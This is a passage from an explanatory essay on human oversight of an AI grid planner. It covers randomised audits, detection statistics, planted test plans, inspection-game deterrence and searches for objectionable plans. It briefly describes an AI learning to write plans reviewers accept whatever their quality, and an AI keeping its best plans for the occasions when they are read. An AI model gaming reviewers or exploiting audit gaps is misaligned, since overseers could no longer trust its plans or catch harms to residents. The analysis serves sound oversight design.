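The random source could be a *beacon*, a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. Nobody can predict the number, and anyone can check later that it was genuine. Before each number appears, the planner must submit a digital fingerprint of its finished plan. A fixed formula combines the fingerprint with the number, and the operators hold the plan for audit if the result falls in the lowest 2% of possible values. The AI therefore can't save its best plans for the occasions when somebody will read them, and the operators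 can't skip an awkward plan unnoticed. davidad suggested a beacon called drand for his 2022 architecture, though there it would help select a compromise between stakeholders. Dalrymple's thesis describes another use, checking proofs that rely on random sampling.

The reviewer doesn't see the proof because it covers only what the world model contains. A reviewer who saw it might spend the half hour rechecking the verifier's work on frequency limits. Hiding the proof can't remove all of its influence, because the reviewer still knows that every plan in the sample has passed.

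### Stopping a plan or learning from it

A reviewer who reads the plan before anyone carries it out can stop it by objecting. But the review has to finish before the evening the plan covers, so somebody must be available at short notice.

An audit after a plan has been carried out can't help the people it affected, but the reviewer has more evidence. The plan for the street would come with a record of complaints and ambulance calls, and the reviewer could spend a week on it and phone some residents. Looking at a month of plans together might reveal that many ordinary-looking plans had each slightly overloaded the same transformer.

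The operators could also audit the same plan twice. A reviewer would record a verdict before the plan is carried out, and a second person would later investigate what happened. This would give reviewers some of the feedback they otherwise lack, at least on the plans they let through.

### What 200 audits can show

One audit catches a bad plan if the plan is bad, which has probability *p*, and the reviewer then objects, which has probability *d*. The audit therefore produces a catch with probability *p·d* and no catch with probability 1 − *p·d*. If the audits are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail to catch anything is (1 − *p·d*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catch is

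1 − (1 − *p·d*)ⁿ.

With the grid's usual numbers (*p* of 0.1% and *d* of 60%), 200 audits have about an 11% chance of catching a bad plan in a year. Any particular bad plan has a 2% chance of entering the sample and a 60% chance of drawing an objection if it does, so the audits have a 1.2% chance of stopping it. At that rate, they stop about one bad plan every eight years, and about 80 others go ahead in that time.

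The audits cost about £14,000 a year, of which £6,000 pays for the reviewers' time and £8,000 is savings lost to about four false vetoes. They stop 0.12 bad plans a year, so they break even if a bad plan costs about £117,000. The threshold is the same for reading every plan, because reading 2% of the plans at random has 2% of the costs and 2% of the benefits. If a bad plan costs more than this, the operators would do better to read every plan, provided they can find the reviewers. If it costs less, the audits don't pay for themselves through the plans they stop.

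They can also pay for themselves through information. Suppose that 200 audits produce no catch. A large *p* would make that unlikely, so the operators can rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a catch at least 95% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p·d*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p·d* the left side is close to e^(−*npd*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound is

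*p* ≈ 3/(*n·d*).

With 200 audits and a detection rate of 60%, this comes to 2.5%. So even if the audits find nothing all year, there could still be a specification gap of 250 plans, 25 times as many as the grid actually has.

The operators would need about 5,000 audits to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of plans, but 5,000 is half of a year's 10,000 plans. Correcting for the smaller number left unread reduces the requirement to about 4,300. At 200 audits a year, 5,000 would take 25 years, and both the AI and the grid would have changed by then.

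A clean year in this sense can also be rare, because reviewers sometimes object to good plans. With a false-veto rate of 2%, a reviewer would approve 200 good plans without an objection only about 2% of the time. The operators therefore have to investigate each objection, using more than the verifier's own world model, and count only the ones that prove correct.

The bound also depends heavily on *d*. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. If the grid's reviewer did no better, a year of audits that found nothing would be consistent with as many as 3,000 bad plans. An average *d* can also mislead. Suppose the reviewer always recognises six kinds of bad plan and never recognises four others. The average may be 60%, but no number of audits would limit how many bad plans of the other four kinds there could be.

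In his thesis, Dalrymple objects to relying on tests of this sort. A test can reveal a safety problem, but he considers finding none very weak evidence that none exists, since users may do things the testers never tried. A random audit gives somewhat better evidence, because it samples from the plans that the grid will use. The bound applies to those plans, but not automatically to next year's. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in legal work. Lawyers can measure how reliably software searches a fixed set of documents, because they know the set's size, but a judgement about one AI-drafted document doesn't carry over to the next.

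Small audits are much better at detecting a large failure. If an update to the AI raised *p* to 5%, the reviewer would catch a bad plan about once every 33 audits, or every two months. The operators would almost certainly learn of the problem within a year. A single catch may also reveal a missing constraint that, once added, would stop many later bad plans.

### Reading the riskier plans more often

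The operators could raise the chance of an audit for plans that have high stakes or that differ most from anything the grid has done before.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 plans involve long power cuts or unusual switching, and that these include six of the ten bad ones. Instead of reading 2% of everything, the operators read 150 of the 500 and 50 of the remaining 9,500:

| | Uniform sample | Weighted sample |
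|---|---|---|
| Riskier plans read, out of 500 | 10 | 150 |
| Other plans read, out of 9,500 | 190 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one catch in a year | 11% | 70% |
| Bad plans possible among the 9,500 after no catches there | 250 | 950 |

The weighted sample stops about nine times as many bad plans at roughly the same cost. Among the 500 riskier plans, reading a plan is worth the expense if a bad one costs more than about £9,700, so the operators should probably read them all. But they would then learn much less about the other 9,500.

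The operators also have to correct their estimate of *p*. Suppose the reviewer catches two bad plans in a year, both from the riskier group. The operators audit 30% of that group, so each catch represents 1/0.3, or about 3.3, plans. Two catches represent about 6.7 plans, and dividing by *d* gives an estimate of about 11 bad plans that year. If the operators instead treated two catches in 200 audits as a 1% rate across all plans, they might divide by *d* and conclude that there were 167.

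Each catch among the ordinary plans would stand for 190, since the operators read only one in 190 of them. A single catch would add more than 300 to the estimate, so the estimate could vary widely from year to year. If the operators gave some plans no chance of selection, no correction could make the estimate cover them.

How often the operators read a plan depends on how they decide which plans are risky. If they use the world model to score the stakes, the plan for the street will get a low score, and they would read it about a quarter as often as under uniform sampling. A novelty score might flag it the first time, but by the tenth evening the same plan would look routine.

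*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives a reason to keep part of the sample purely random. It simulates using AI to flag suspect payments for review in SNAP, an American food-assistance programme. Even if the AI flags every error it can detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the number to 27, because the AI cannot detect some types of error. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the grid's operators face the same difficulty with any score they use to choose plans to audit.

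### Test plans with known faults

Every bound so far depends on *d*, and real plans include too few bad ones to measure it. To measure it, the operators can have engineers write plans that pass the verifier but that informed people would reject, and mix them with real plans. The share of these test plans that the reviewer objects to is an estimate of *d*. If the reviewer approves one, the software discards it before it can move a switch. The operators can measure the false-veto rate in the same way, using plans known to be good.

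Other fields already do this. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. On the grid, those rates would raise the threshold for reading every plan from £117,000 to about £520,000. Noticing an error also had little effect on what the experts did next. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A test on the grid should therefore record whether the reviewer stops the plan.

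*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They noticed omissions about as often as false statements, which is mildly encouraging for auditors who need to notice what a plan fails to consider.

The number of test plans limits how precise the measurement can be. If a reviewer stops 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. At 45%, a year of 200 audits that find no bad plans is consistent with up to about 330 bad plans, instead of 250.

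Test plans may also keep reviewers alert. In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among similar objects and report whether it is there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people do much worse when the target seldom appears. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the searches and 30% when targets appeared in 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

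The grid's bad plans are rarer still, at one in a thousand. The psychologists Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs obtained data on such rare targets from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had little to lose, but they did have a list of what to look for. If the grid's auditors caught 27% of the bad plans they reviewed, a year in which they found none would be consistent with up to about 560 bad plans.

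*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare. People remain about as able to tell a target from a non-target, but they want more evidence before they report one. In plan review, this would lower *d* and *f* together. The average effect may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared in less than 1% of cases.

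If reviewers miss bad plans because they don't expect to see any, test plans should help by making bad plans more common. A sample of 200 real plans would usually contain no bad ones, but adding 50 bad test plans would make one plan in five bad. To get the same mix for a reviewer who reads all 10,000 plans, the operators would have to write 2,500 test plans. A reviewer who reads a small sample might therefore catch a larger share of the bad plans they read than one who reads everything.

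*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested this approach on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra searches with a known target among 250 real ones and told them afterwards where the target had been. False alarms stayed very rare. Many countries already require something similar in airport screening. X-ray machines add a fictitious gun or bomb to the image of a real bag and notify screeners immediately if they find it. US screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to retrain.

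Other experiments found that the improvement comes with more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of using the same effort on simulated breast scans. In one, two people read each scan. In the other, one person read it and used the time saved to read extra scans that always contained a target. With the more realistic images, the extra scans raised both hits and false alarms, and people's ability to tell scans with targets from scans without them stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. For the grid, suppose that test plans doubled *d* from 30% to 60% but quadrupled *f* from 1% to 4%. The threshold for reading every plan would rise slightly, from about £167,000 to £183,000. In an audit of 200 plans, however, there would be only about six more false vetoes a year, which the operators might gladly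 accept.

The timing of feedback to reviewers also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards reporting nothing was larger when people received feedback after every search, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Operators should therefore tell reviewers promptly how they did on the test plans, but avoid repeatedly confirming that ordinary plans were fine. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their errors don't average out.

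The most serious limitation is that people improve only at finding the sort of thing the tests contain. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had students search for either a T or an O. When all the test searches contained the same letter, the students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe's group, in which including water bottles in 44% of the bags did not help people find guns, which appeared in 1%.

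The specification gap consists largely of hazards that nobody has thought of, and engineers can't write test plans about those. If they know about ventilators, they will add them to the model. A reviewer could score 90% on the test plans and still miss the street, so the measured *d* is probably too high. The operators could reduce this error by asking outsiders, such as nurses or engineers from another grid, to write the test plans in secret. They could also test reviewers on each newly discovered hazard that those reviewers haven't yet heard about. That would come closest to measuring how people respond to a hazard that the engineers overlooked.

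### Whether an audit deters the planner

A tax office audits few returns, but the chance of an audit gives people a reason to be honest. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose that the company supplying the grid's AI can save an amount *G* on a plan by taking a harmful shortcut. The operators audit a share *q* of the plans, and if they catch the shortcut, the company loses the saving and pays a penalty *F*. It keeps the saving with probability 1 − *q·d* and pays the penalty with probability *q·d*, so the shortcut loses money on average when

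*F* > *G* × (1 − *q·d*)/(*q·d*).

If auditors check 2% of plans and detect 60% of the bad ones they check, *q·d* is 1.2%, and the penalty has to be about 82 times the saving to deter a shortcut. For a shortcut that saves £500, that is about £41,000, which a contract could plausibly impose, so a small audit can deter far more bad plans than it catches.

The operators also have to keep auditing when they find nothing. If the company behaves well, the audits look like a waste of money, and the operators will be tempted to cut them. Once they do, the company gains from taking shortcuts again. In the standard solution, both sides therefore act partly at random. The company takes shortcuts just often enough to make auditing worth its cost, and the operators audit just often enough that the company gains nothing on average from a shortcut. If the penalty is larger, the operators audit less, and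 the company takes shortcuts as often as before. The operators can avoid this by committing publicly to a fixed audit rate, and a beacon lets the company confirm that they are keeping to it.

None of this works on a planner that doesn't respond to penalties. The AI that cut off the street was minimising cost within its constraints, and neither its objective nor its model included the chance of an audit. It would have issued the same plan even if people had read 90% of its plans. The operators could train it on audit results, but it might then learn to write plans that reviewers accept, whether or not the plans are good, as the models of Wen and colleagues did. A penalty also wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to cause one great harm and didn't care what happened to it afterwards.

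Deterring the company is more promising, but it can reasonably refuse to pay £41,000 for the street plan, which met every constraint the operators gave it. Penalties suit shortcuts that the company knew or should have known were harmful, such as removing street names because reviewers kept objecting to them, but they do little to prevent honest omissions.

### Ballots and plans

Elections have the best-developed random audits. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the machines' results. They keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they can't get it, they count every ballot by hand. A risk limit of 5% means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 5% chance of ending without correcting the result.

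The sample can be small. Suppose the reported winner leads by 5% of the ballots. A misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so if the winner is wrong, the machines must have misread at least 2.5% of the ballots. A person who looks at a misread ballot will nearly always see the error, so *d* is close to 100%. The formula for the upper bound then shows that about 120 ballots without an error are enough to rule out an error rate of 2.5%. This number is almost the same for an election with a hundred thousand voters as for one with ten million. Methods used in practice need slightly more ballots, and many more if the auditors find errors.

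The grid's 200 audits provide the same amount of evidence, since 200 × 0.6 is also 120, so they too rule out an error rate above 2.5%. That limit is enough to confirm the winner of an election with a 5% lead, because misreading fewer than 2.5% of ballots can't change who won. It is of little use for the grid, where each bad plan harms somebody regardless of how many others are good.

The election officials also know what they are looking for. The ballot shows which candidate the voter marked, and written rules usually settle unclear marks. No document shows whether the plan for the street is acceptable, and two sensible reviewers may disagree about it. Officials who find too many errors can do a full hand count, which gives the right answer. If the grid's operators confirmed that a plan was bad, they could read every plan for a month, but with a 60% detection rate they would still miss four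 bad plans in ten. Even if they read all 10,000 plans and found nothing, they couldn't rule out three bad ones, because a reader who misses 40% of bad plans will miss all three about 6% of the time.

### A plan that happens only once

Random audits work best when mistakes recur and people survive them. Suppose instead that a single plan in ten years would destroy the region's largest transformers, which take more than a year to replace. The audits would have a 1.2% chance of stopping it. Auditing the plan afterwards would be too late, and ten years without a problem beforehand would not be reassuring, because we would expect the same record before a plan of this kind.

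Reviewers could read every plan with irreversible effects. This would raise the chance of stopping the plan from 1.2% to 60%, assuming they recognised the danger as easily as in other bad plans. But a person or program would first have to identify which plans are irreversible. Plans that could damage a large transformer are easy to list. The plan for the street could kill someone on a ventilator, but it would not be listed because the model records only an evening without power.

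Approving a policy raises the same problem. The stakeholders in davidad's architecture vote only once, so there is no series of approvals to sample. The operators could audit the controller's actions while it was running, which would work for small, repeated mistakes but not if the first serious mistake was too damaging to recover from.

Carrying out a plan in small increments, as Drexler proposes, makes more of it reversible. If the AI planned a month of cuts to the street and had to ask permission again each evening, an objection after the first evening would prevent the rest, though someone on the street might not survive that first evening. With 30 separate chances of selection, the audits would have about a 30% chance of stopping the cuts at some point during the month, as long as a reviewer who missed the problem once could still notice it the next time.

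## Using AI to find the plans people would reject

A random audit can only sample plans the AI has already written, and nearly all of them are harmless. AI could instead search for bad plans that the specification allows, for people to read. The search can run before the grid's AI has issued any plans, so it might even find the one that would destroy the region's largest transformers.

davidad's 2022 architecture includes two searches of this kind. Some of the services that help stakeholders express their wishes would generate trajectories that satisfy the current specification but that people would probably disapprove of strongly. Some of the services that build the world model would generate trajectories that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. An objectionable trajectory suggests a fault in the specification, and a surprising one suggests a fault in the model.

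### How the search works

davidad gave each search only a sentence, but the loop would presumably go something like this. Software proposes a trajectory for the grid, such as a week of switching decisions with their modelled effects. It discards the trajectory if the world model rules it out or if it breaks a constraint. Otherwise, it estimates how strongly people would object, and then alters the trajectory to raise that estimate. In symbols, it looks for the trajectory *τ* that maximises

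*D*(*τ*), where *τ* is possible in *M* and satisfies *S*.

Here *D* is the estimated disapproval, *M* is the world model and *S* is the specification. To find surprising trajectories, the software would drop *S* and replace *D* with an estimate of how unlikely people would consider the trajectory.

A reviewer then sees in plain terms which streets lost power that week, when and for how long. The reviewer doesn't have to read a formula, which people do badly, or think of a bad plan unaided. A week when the same street loses power every evening is too rare for an auditor to find by imagining examples, but a search could find one quickly because each extra evening on the same street looks slightly worse than the last.

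The reviewer's verdict goes back into the search. If the reviewer objects, the search has found part of the specification gap before anyone was harmed, and specialists can amend the specification. If the reviewer approves, *D* was too high, and the approval corrects it. Reviewers can also give corrections, critiques and rankings, which *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists among the forms of feedback that AI systems can learn from.

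davidad wanted software to keep track of changes to both the model and people's stated preferences, because a change to the model can put the preferences out of date. If engineers added home medical equipment to the grid's model, people might reject a week that they had approved before.

The search also needs a rule against repetition. Without one, it could find the plan for one street, then return the same plan for each of the district's other 199 streets and take up the reviewer's whole year.

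### Showing what a formula allows

Some existing tools do a simpler version of this search, without estimating disapproval. STL Debugger, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, takes a formula and produces an example that satisfies it. Its developers used it while writing formal definitions of dangerous situations on motorways. Their early definition of danger was too loose, and the tool soon produced an example in which two vehicles met it despite being too far apart to matter to each other. The developers then adopted a stricter definition.

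The tool can also compare two versions of a formula by producing an example that satisfies only one of them. If the grid's engineers added a constraint, the tool could show them a plan that the old specification allowed and the new one forbids.

An arbitrary example is most useful when the fault is so broad that almost any example shows it. The engineer who wanted a blinking red light might happen to see the fault, because a light that never comes on is about the simplest behavior that satisfies the formula. But most weeks that keep unserved energy under the grid's limit are unremarkable, so an arbitrary one would probably look fine.

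Ammann's 2026 thesis also calls for software that retrieves counterexamples when a proof fails and uses them in the next round of search. Such a counterexample shows how a system could break its specification. The plan for the street meets its specification, so the software can't find it without some information about what people value.

### Predicting objections

One option is to train a model on people's past verdicts and use it as *D*. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only chooses what people read.

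Suppose such a predictor flags half of the grid's ten bad plans and 2% of the good ones. The reviewer reads about 205 plans, of which five are bad, and stops three of the bad ones. Reviewing a random sample of the same size would stop about one bad plan every eight years. The reviews of flagged plans cost about £6,000 in time and £8,000 in lost savings, so they are worthwhile if a bad plan costs more than about £4,700. The threshold for random audits is £117,000. The £4,700 figure is somewhat optimistic, because the good plans that the predictor flags are likely to look suspicious to the reviewer too. If the reviewer blocked 20% of those good plans instead of 2%, the threshold would be about £29,000.

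The operators would have to check the predictor against careful human judgement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described this kind of arrangement in a February 2025 essay, with AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, gives the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but time for only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the teacher's 100 grades are used to pick the most accurate model, which sets the grades for the other 900. The models' developers don't know which assignments the teacher has graded, so their models have to grade all of them well.

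The post invited developers to enter a trial of the idea. Between 50 and 70 jurors would compare some of the roughly 4,300 open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on, and competing models would estimate the importance of every project. Buterin committed over $170,000, which the organisers would divide among the projects using a combination of the most accurate models. The post was published before the trial had any results.

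It also proposed a trial that is closer to plan review. Models would predict which posts on the social network X will receive a *community note*, a correction written by other users. People could then look at those posts first. The hope is that this would cut the average wait for a note from five hours to as little as 30 minutes.

The grid's operators couldn't use the teacher's method unchanged, because bad plans are too rare. A jury that carefully judged 100 random plans would probably find nothing wrong with any of them, so a model that never predicted an objection would get a perfect score. The operators could add test plans with known faults. They could also ask jurors which of two plans is harder on local residents, much as the Ethereum jurors judged which of two projects mattered more to a third, and by how much. The predictor could learn from the answers even if both plans were acceptable.

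This kind of predictor can find new versions of what people have already objected to. If jurors disliked a plan that kept disconnecting one farm, the predictor might also flag a plan that kept disconnecting the same street. But it would be unlikely to flag a kind of harm that no juror had noticed, such as slow damage to a transformer.

The search tends to find harmless plans that the predictor scores too highly, and the predictor improves when a reviewer approves them. But nobody reads a harmful plan that gets a low score, so nobody corrects the score. The operators would therefore still need to audit some plans at random. They would also have to keep the predictor out of the planner's training, or the planner might learn to write harmful plans that get low scores.

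### Situations the specification's author never considered

Software can also look for plans where the specification gives no evidence of what its author wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an AI should treat its written objective as evidence of what the author wanted, taking into account the situations the author had in mind when writing it.

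In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only places without lava, so her objective doesn't mention it, and a robot that takes the objective literally may drive into lava. But in the places Alice considered, the robot would have behaved the same way whether her objective had no penalty for lava or an enormous one. The fact that she left lava out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot driving into it.

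The method makes this precise by assuming that authors usually write objectives that work well in their own tests:

P(written objective | true objective, tests) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

*V* is how well the resulting behaviour in the tests scores on the true objective, and *β* is how skilled the author is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective.

Suppose the grid's engineers could write a specification with or without a limit on unserved energy. In their tests, the choice that matches what they truly want is 3 units better than the other, and *β* is 1. Engineers who care about unserved energy would include the limit with probability *e*³/(*e*³ + 1), or about 95%, and engineers who don't care would include it about 5% of the time. Finding the limit in the specification therefore multiplies the odds that the engineers care by about 20.

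Now suppose that no street lost power twice in a week in any of the tests. A limit on repeated cuts would have made no difference in those tests, so engineers who cared about repeated cuts would have been as likely to leave it out as engineers who didn't. The software therefore can't infer from the missing limit whether the engineers cared about repeated cuts.

To handle this uncertainty, the robot in the paper samples several objectives that Alice might plausibly have had and chooses a route that does well even under the worst of them. In simulations, robots that did this drove into lava much less often than robots that took the objective literally. But they would also avoid something unfamiliar and good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this.

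*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops a way to choose which questions to ask people. In its example, a shopper teaches software to pick flights by price and number of stops, but forgets about overnight flights because the software has never wrongly picked one. The software then offers the shopper two objectives, one that would select an overnight flight for $6 and one that would select a daytime flight for $8. The shopper chooses the second, so the software learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to the shopper.

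The method picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the true objective. It calculates this as the software's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the objective. If the software thinks there is a 50% chance that the grid's engineers would object to nightly cuts on one street, a reliable answer provides one bit of information. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the answer provides only 0.08 bits on average. If the engineers give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the answer in the 50% case provides about 0.53 bits.

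In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, questions chosen this way worked substantially better than random ones. But a computer simulated the answers using the same formula that the software used to interpret them, and real people's answers are unlikely to fit that formula so closely.

Unlike a predictor trained on past verdicts, this method can flag a kind of plan that nobody has objected to before. It could find the nightly cuts because the engineers never tested repeated ones. For the same reason, it may waste the reviewer's time on harmless plans that do something new, such as using a switch for the first time. The method also needs a record of what the engineers tested, and the possibilities it considers have to include the true objective or something close to it.

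### Measuring side effects

Other researchers have tried to measure how much an action disturbs things that the objective leaves out, without having to list every such thing. They usually use these measurements to make the AI avoid large disturbances, but the operators could also use them to choose which plans people read.

A common approach, according to *Be Considerate* (2021), is to subtract a penalty from the AI's reward in proportion to how much the state it produces differs from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures this difference by which states the AI can still reach. If the AI breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

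*Attainable utility preservation* measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best result the AI could achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The penalty is in proportion to

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

The other goals don't have to relate to human values. Randomly generated goals worked in very simple simulations, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single goal, which software learned without human labels, was enough in more complicated simulations.

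But this formula measures what the AI can still do. Cutting off one street hardly affects the grid AI's ability to pursue other goals, so the plan would get a low penalty. *Be Considerate* also describes a measure of a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much they can influence what happens next. Residents who can't cook or heat their homes in the evening have lost much of that influence, so this measure would be much more likely to flag the plan.

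*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the *Q* values with scores from any collection of overseers, such as small AI models or simple rules. The only requirement is that their scores change when an action departs from the cautious baseline. The overseers don't have to agree on what the AI should do.

On the grid, the baseline would be the fallback schedule. Suppose that it cuts off seven streets in a week, one each evening, and that 140 homes lose power once. The plan for the street cuts off the same 20 homes seven times. The operators score two things that the specification ignores: the most evenings any street loses power and the number of homes affected. They divide each difference by the fallback's value so that homes don't swamp evenings:

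| Plan | Most evenings for any street | Homes affected | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback schedule | 1 | 140 | 0 |
| Typical plan | 2 | 130 | 1.1 |
| Plan for the street | 7 | 20 | 6.9 |
| Plan with no cuts at all | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The plan for the street stands out even if nobody has objected to anything like it before. The plan with no cuts also scores higher than a typical plan, because the formula counts improvements as differences. This would be a nuisance if the score blocked plans, but here it only means that someone reads one plan unnecessarily.

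The choice of baseline matters. Comparing each week with the previous one would have the same weakness as a novelty score, because the plan for the street would score zero in its second week. Even with a fixed baseline, the measure could miss slow damage to a transformer.

Overman and Bayati use the total difference, Δ, to choose actions automatically. The system takes the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is the AI's own score for the action and *λ* sets how cautious the system is. After each action, *λ* changes by

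*η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

Here *ℓ* is the resulting harm, from 0 to 1, *α* is the average harm the operators will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 1% and *η* at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises *λ* by 0.099 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.001. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm then stays within the target, whatever situations arise, provided the baseline is safe enough. In their tests on coding tasks and games, harm rates closely matched the targets.

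The guarantee covers only recorded harm. If a hospital never connects a death with the plan for the street, the system counts that week as harmless and becomes slightly less cautious. A reviewer who looked at the plan because of its high score could object before anyone is hurt.

### Hazards outside the world model

If the world model has no ventilators, no search can generate a trajectory in which one stops. But a search may show a person something that makes them think of the missing variable. For example, a search for surprising trajectories might produce a month in which the street loses power every evening and the model records no injuries. A nurse might be surprised that nobody was hurt and ask what the model counts as an injury.

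To find that month, the search has to predict what would surprise a nurse, which requires knowledge that the world model lacks. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about power cuts and illness, so if someone asked who the cuts might hurt, its answer might well include people who use home medical equipment. But it would need a description of the homes. If it had only a list of feeder numbers, it would probably do no better than a human reader with the same list.

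Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' harder experiments suggest another way to find hazards that nobody has named. The robot had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each square of the map. Lava produced different readings from dirt or grass, so the robot treated its objective as unreliable there and avoided the lava. It did worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then received a familiar label.

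The grid's model does something similar when it treats every home as an ordinary customer. Raw meter readings might still contain a clue that a home is unusual, since a ventilator that runs all night uses power when most appliances are off. Software could then show a reviewer that a plan kept cutting off that home, even without identifying the machine.

davidad's proposal has a further safeguard, because its world model is really a large set of models. A commenter under his post summarised the hope that, for any harmful policy, at least one model in the set would show the harm, so the policy would fail the proof. For the street, that could be the more cautious kind of model that counts every long outage as a possible injury.

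The operators could use such a model to choose which plans people read, without letting it block any. If it flagged the 500 plans with long cuts or unusual switching, blocking them all would lose about £1 million in savings. Having someone read them would cost £15,000, plus any savings lost when the reader wrongly vetoed a plan.

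## Plan summaries written for human readers

Reading the 500 plans that a cautious model flags costs £15,000, because each takes half an hour. If software reduced every plan to a summary that takes a minute to read, one person could read all 10,000 summaries in about 170 hours, for £10,000. The operators would no longer have to choose which plans people see.

If the false-veto rate stayed at 2%, the reader would still block good plans that would have saved about £400,000 a year. The reader catches 60% of bad plans when reading full plans. On those figures, reviewing summaries would cost less per bad plan stopped, as long as the reader caught more than about 35% of the bad plans. Whether a reader could catch that many depends on what the summaries leave out.

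### Two summaries of the same week

Suppose that the plan for the street covers one week, that each cut lasts three hours, and that each of the 20 homes would have used 1 kW. One summary gives totals:

- Frequency stays in bounds all week.
- Unserved energy is 420 kWh (limit 500 kWh).
- Modelled risk of injury is below one in a million.

Another lists who loses power and how often:

- Mill Lane (20 homes) has no power from 5pm to 8pm on all seven evenings.
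- No other street loses power.

Both summaries are accurate, but only the second, which is shorter, lets a reader object for the same reason as someone who reads the whole plan. The first contains nothing to object to, and the fallback schedule, which cuts off 140 homes once each, would produce the same three lines because its unserved energy is also 420 kWh.

A summariser could write the first summary by following its instructions well. If the operators ask for whatever bears on safety, the only written definition of safety it can use is the specification. How often one street loses power doesn't affect whether the plan passes, so the summariser could treat it as a detail and leave it out. But a plan in the specification gap is bad because of something the specification ignores, so a summary that includes only what is relevant to the specification will omit the reason the plan is bad.

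A reader who sees only totals can't tell a bad plan from a good one with the same totals, so the detection rate would fall to about the false-veto rate of 2%. The reader would stop one bad plan every five years and still block 200 good ones a year. The summaries would then be worth reading only if a bad plan cost more than about £2 million.

A good summary could also raise the detection rate. The full plan might record the seven cuts on seven different pages, among hundreds of switching operations, and a tired reader might never connect them. The second summary puts them on one line. Its designer had to realise that repeated cuts were worth showing, and the people who wrote the specification went wrong largely because they missed that repeated cuts mattered. But the designer can guess more freely than they can, because an unnecessary line in a summary wastes a few seconds, while an unnecessary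 constraint blocks good plans.

### Showing what the specification ignores

The world model tracks many more variables than the three constraints cover. Software can compare each variable with its usual value and list the largest changes. Under the fallback schedule, a given street loses power about once in 29 weeks, so power cuts on seven evenings in one week would be at the top of the list, even if nobody had thought to ask about repeated cuts.

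If the model has 5,000 independent, normally distributed variables, about 13 of them will be more than three standard deviations from their average in an ordinary week. A list of ten will always be full, so the reader needs to see how unusual each item is. If the model has a separate variable for each home's supply, Mill Lane alone could fill the list and push out a second problem. Software can group variables that move together, but this hides differences within the group, such as one home that stays dark longer than its neighbours.

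The stakeholder reports in davidad's 2022 architecture would instead let readers compare the proposed policy with what would happen without it. The comparison leaves out whatever would happen either way, so there is less to read, but it can also omit a hazard that is present in both cases.

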